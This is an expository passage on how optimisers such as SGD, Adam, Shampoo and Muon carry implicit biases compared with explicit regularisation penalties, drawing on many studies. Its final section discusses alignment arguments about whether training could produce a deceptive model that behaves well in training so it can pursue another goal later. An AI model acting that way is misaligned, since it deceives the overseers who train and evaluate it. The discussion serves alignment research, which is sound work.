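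In the abstract of a later version of the talk, Ma (2019) reported that such penalties improved accuracy, especially when training lacked other regularisation, such as implicit regularisation or data augmentation. Explicit and implicit regularisers therefore seem to have overlapping effects, but this doesn't show that one can fully replace the other, which Ma raised only as a question in the slides.

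### Whether a penalty keeps its meaning

The formulas for gradient noise provide another argument for separation, though it isn't Ma's. SGD's variance penalty is roughly proportional to η/B, so it changes whenever engineers choose a new batch size to suit their processors. An explicit penalty with a fixed coefficient doesn't change with the batch size, but if it uses gradients of small groups of examples, as Novack and colleagues' penalties did, engineers must also fix the group size.

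Hardware can affect which optimiser looks best. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that Muon, a recent optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, trained language models faster than Mars, a version of AdamW that reduces gradient noise. Semenov and colleagues had found the opposite. Wen and colleagues think batch size explains most of the disagreement. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens on 128 processors, while Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer, apparently on one to eight processors.

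The best strength for an explicit regulariser can still depend on the optimiser and its settings. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, an optimiser that uses only the signs of averaged gradients, and about 0.1 for AdamW. This form of weight decay adds no term to the loss, but Geiping and colleagues used a penalty that does, and they tied its coefficient to the learning rate. A penalty keeps its formula when the hardware or optimiser changes, but engineers may have to retune its strength.

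### The case for using the optimiser's bias

Pascanu and colleagues claim that every optimiser favours some solutions over others. They want researchers to understand these biases and design optimisers around them, instead of judging optimisers mainly by speed. In their view, the optimiser also limits what a network can learn in practice. A recurrent network can in theory carry out any computation, but the gradients needed to learn some computations may vanish.

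Their examples use preconditioners, which multiply the gradient by a matrix P:

θ ← θ − ηP∇L.

In Adam, the preconditioner P is diagonal, so it rescales each weight's gradient separately. In Shampoo, P also has off-diagonal entries, which account for how changing one weight affects another's gradient. Suppose the loss is ½(a + b − 1)² and both weights start at zero. With a step size of 1, gradient descent moves each weight by 1, as if the other were fixed, so their sum reaches 2 instead of 1. A method that accounts for their joint effect moves each by ½. Pascanu and colleagues expect that avoiding such wasted movement makes a network use less of its capacity for each task, so that later tasks overwrite less of what it has already learned.

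One experiment compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo on a network with one hidden layer that learned three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels rearranged differently. Each optimiser was tuned separately and started from the same weights, and training on each task stopped when test error was lowest. Averaged over ten runs, Shampoo had the best final accuracy across the three tasks. The networks it trained also used fewer independent directions in their hidden layer.

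In a second test, a network learned the ten digits two at a time, with one pass through the data for each pair. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, and a lower learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo, it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

Pascanu and colleagues describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a proposed method. The tests are good evidence that an optimiser can affect forgetting, but they don't include a penalty designed to prevent it, so they don't show whether it is better to build this preference into the optimiser or into a penalty.

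### A preconditioner that favours sparse weights

The second example comes from Powerpropagation, a method that replaces each weight θ with φ|φ|^(α−1), where α is above one and training adjusts φ. By the chain rule, a small step in φ changes θ by

−ηα²|θ|^β × ∂L/∂θ, with β = 2(α − 1)/α.

For example, β is 1 when α = 2. Pascanu and colleagues point out that an optimiser can do the same without changing the network if it multiplies each entry of the gradient by |θ|^β. Weights near zero then hardly move, so training relies on weights that are already large, and engineers can delete many of the others with little effect on accuracy.

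Suppose a model predicts θ₁ + θ₂, the target is 1, and the weights start at 0.1 and 0.01. Gradient descent adds the same amount to both and ends at (0.545, 0.455). With β = 1 and small steps, the preconditioner multiplies both by the same factor and ends at (0.909, 0.091).

Pascanu and colleagues argue that no standard penalty added to the loss can reproduce the exact effect, but they don't prove it. In this small model, a function does select the same endpoint. Among all exact fits, (0.909, 0.091) has the lowest value of

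θ₁ ln(θ₁/0.1) + θ₂ ln(θ₂/0.01).

But this function contains the starting weights, so their claim is still plausible for a single penalty that has to work from every start.

The preconditioner slows training, and β and the learning rate need careful tuning. Pascanu and colleagues accept these drawbacks in return for sparsity. They also note that Powerpropagation loses much of its benefit under ordinary Adam, which corrects for the small gradients that hold weights near zero. An optimiser can therefore undo an inductive bias that engineers have built into the network.

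### Two objections

One of two objections Pascanu and colleagues discuss is that changing how a model represents its weights can achieve whatever an optimiser can, so researchers could fix the optimiser and search only over models. They don't dispute the equivalence, but reply that some preferences may be expressed more easily or with fewer resources in the optimiser, and that someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model can change the optimiser but not the architecture.

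*Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning* (2026) describes the other route, which is to choose the representation so that noisy training favours the desired predictors without a penalty. The reply about pretrained models is weaker against Ma's proposal, because engineers can add a penalty during fine-tuning too.

The other objection is that people shouldn't design such preferences by hand when a system could learn what it needs from data. Pascanu and colleagues answer that learning everything from data is unrealistic. They add that current methods already contain preferences, chosen or not, so researchers might as well make them explicit and use them. Ma's proposal also requires someone to choose a preference, so the two sides mostly agree on this point.

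### Faster optimisers in linear regression

If optimisation were easy to separate from regularisation, a faster optimiser would reach the same solution sooner. In *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) worked out when this happens in linear regression with more features than examples. Starting from zero with a fixed preconditioner P, training finds the exact fit with the smallest value of θᵀP⁻¹θ, so the optimiser's bias is equivalent to an explicit preference for small values of that quantity.

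Natural gradient descent sets P to the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which in this model is the covariance of the features. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and the only training example has input (1, 0.1) and target 1. Gradient descent finds weights of about (0.99, 0.10), while natural gradient descent finds (0.5, 5). The table gives the expected squared error on new inputs for two possible sets of true weights that both fit the example.

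| True weights | Gradient descent | Natural gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.0002 | 0.5 |
| (0, 10) | 1.96 | 0.5 |

We can't tell from the training data which method is better here. Amari and colleagues prove more generally that the best preconditioner for noiseless labels depends on the true weights, which are usually unknown. Natural gradient descent does better when labels are noisy, when the model can't represent the true function, or when the signal lies in features that vary little. Gradient descent does better with clean labels and a signal spread evenly over the weights. Small neural networks showed the same trends.

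These results require the Fisher matrix of the whole data distribution, which the researchers estimated from extra unlabelled data. When they computed the matrix from the training examples alone, natural gradient descent reached the same solution as gradient descent. So in this model, an optimiser can be faster without changing the solution, as Ma's proposal requires.

### Muon and the order of learning

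Muon became popular because it trains networks quickly. It splits the update for each weight matrix into singular components, each with a direction and a size, and sets all the sizes to about one. If ordinary gradient descent would move 100 times as far along one component as along another, Muon moves about equally far along both.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares how gradient descent and a simplified version of Muon, called spectral gradient descent, learn in deep linear networks. Gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first and slows down near a saddle point before learning each new one. Spectral gradient descent learns all patterns at the same rate and avoids these delays.

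The researchers then trained small networks on MNIST images with one extra bright pixel whose position revealed the digit. In the main experiment, SGD relied more on the shape of the digit and Muon more on the pixel. SGD did better than Muon on images without the pixel, but this reversed as the researchers made the pixel brighter in training. SGD learns the stronger feature first, which helps only if that feature is the useful one.

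In another task, a linear network was trained to apply one simple rule across seven input formats and seven output formats. The training data covered only 14 of the 49 possible input-output pairings. SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted these 14 perfectly, but only SGD produced correct outputs for the other 35. Spectral gradient descent memorised each training pairing separately, and its hidden layer used many more independent directions than SGD's.

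This is the opposite of what Pascanu and colleagues found with Shampoo, which also reduces to spectral gradient descent when it doesn't accumulate past gradients. The tasks and measurements differ, but the comparison suggests that researchers can't yet reliably predict an optimiser's bias from its update rule.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, found that the same behaviour can help. On image datasets where some classes had 20 times as many examples as others, Muon was more accurate on the rare classes than two comparable optimisers, especially early in training. In their linear model with square loss, gradient descent and spectral gradient descent eventually reach the same solution, so the spectral method's advantage there depends on stopping early.

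Such comparisons also depend on the rule to be learned. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) points out that one earlier test, in which Adam did well, used a rule that a network could begin to learn from a single input. In a strict parity task, a network gets no information about the answer unless it uses all the relevant inputs together.

### Language models with equal pretraining loss

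Two optimisers that reach the same pretraining loss do not necessarily produce equally useful language models. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed this using artificial text for which the lowest possible loss could be calculated. Once models had almost reached that minimum, further training barely changed their loss but kept improving their accuracy on other tasks.

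Liu and colleagues also proved that SGD prefers flatter solutions among those with the lowest loss. They didn't need to add label noise, because the next word in a text is uncertain, which keeps the gradients of individual examples from vanishing. In their models, the trace of the Hessian correlated with performance on other tasks. They couldn't train models to the lowest possible loss on real text, so these results concern simplified data.

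Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, compared Muon and AdamW on real text. For a model with three billion parameters, Muon lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029 and raised average accuracy on other tasks by 2.3 percentage points. But at the same pretraining loss, the two optimisers gave almost the same loss on those tasks. By this measure, Muon behaves like a pure optimiser. An average could still hide differences in what the models learned, as in the forecasting experiment of Cortesi and colleagues. Wen and colleagues also found that Muon's speed advantage over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

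Chen and colleagues then built a bias into training deliberately. Their method, Nexus, makes a copy of the model and takes K short steps on it, each of length γ and each using a different mini-batch. It passes the total movement to AdamW in place of the gradient. Each step changes the point at which Nexus computes the next gradient, which is also how batch order creates a penalty in SGD. On average, they show, Nexus approximately minimises

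γ ΣLᵢ − γ² (K − 1)/(4K) Σ cos(∇Lᵢ, ∇Lⱼ),

where the second sum covers all pairs of different mini-batches. The cosine is largest when two gradients point in the same direction, so the term favours weights from which learning one kind of text also helps with another. The table shows results for the three-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Pretraining loss | Average accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
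| AdamW | 1.606 | 37.1% |
| Nexus, γ = 0.01 | 1.598 | 38.2% |
| Nexus, γ = 0.04 | 1.600 | 39.5% |
| Nexus, γ = 0.10 | 1.602 | 40.2% |
| Nexus, γ = 0.40 | 1.622 | 37.7% |

The step length γ acts like the strength of a penalty, and setting it too high raises the pretraining loss. Nexus adds almost no computation. The most striking gain, from 44% to 59% on the mathematics test GSM8K, disappeared under a different learning rate schedule, where AdamW scored 60% and Nexus 59%. The average over all tasks still rose, from 41.0% to 43.4%.

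Nexus combines the two positions. Its designers first wrote down a preference, as Ma recommends, and then used the update rule to apply it with little computation, as Pascanu and colleagues recommend. But Nexus doesn't yet work equally well with every optimiser. It did worse on other tasks with Muon than with AdamW, and Chen and colleagues don't know why.

### Changing optimisers between training stages

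If optimisers leave lasting differences in a model, switching optimisers between pretraining and fine-tuning might do harm. Earlier studies reported such harm. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, looked for it in models with 1.2 billion parameters. They mixed AdamW and Muon updates in seven proportions during pretraining and again during fine-tuning, and ran fine-tuning three times for each of the 49 combinations.

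They calculated how much each optimiser helped on its own in each stage, then checked whether matching pairs did better than those separate effects predicted. Matching gave no consistent benefit on average benchmark scores. In a separate test that continued pretraining on the original kind of text, matching seemed to help at a fixed learning rate, but the benefit disappeared once they tuned the rate for each combination. Models did forget less of the pretraining text during fine-tuning when the optimisers matched, so the first optimiser still has some effect after pretraining.

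The researchers conclude that engineers can choose the second optimiser largely independently of the first, but their longer runs make this less certain. The table gives average benchmark scores after fine-tuning.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 24 billion tokens | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Muon, 24 billion tokens | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| AdamW, 193 billion tokens | 22.0 | 21.9 |
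| Muon, 193 billion tokens | 24.7 | 27.6 |

After the shorter pretraining, fine-tuning with Muon helped both models by similar amounts. After the longer pretraining, it added 2.9 points to the model pretrained with Muon and nothing to the other. Using the same optimiser for pretraining and fine-tuning may therefore help only after long pretraining. However, Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned six larger public models that had been pretrained with AdamW, and Muon did as well as AdamW or slightly better on most of them.

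### SGD's bias in arguments about deceptive models

Writers on AI alignment also discuss SGD's bias when they ask whether training could produce a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue another goal later. Many goals would give a model a reason to do this, so some writers argue that a randomly chosen model with good training performance would probably be deceptive. SGD would then have to favour honest models to prevent deception, and these writers doubt that it does. Once a model's goal agrees with the intended one in 99% of cases, they argue, correcting the rest barely lowers the loss, while a better understanding of the world, including the training process, keeps lowering it. This argument is about the order in which a model learns things, and the known effects of step size and noise don't settle it. Quintin Pope, who reviewed 16 papers on such biases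 for alignment researchers, notes that a tendency towards deception or particular values is very hard to express in the available mathematics.

An explicit penalty would let people inspect part of what training favours and keep it fixed when the batch size changes. It could discourage deception only if someone could measure a difference between deceptive and honest models. A penalty that depends only on outputs during training can't distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one that gives the same outputs, and nobody has shown that a penalty on sharpness or weight size can. Among models with the same loss and the same penalty, the optimiser would still determine which one training reaches.
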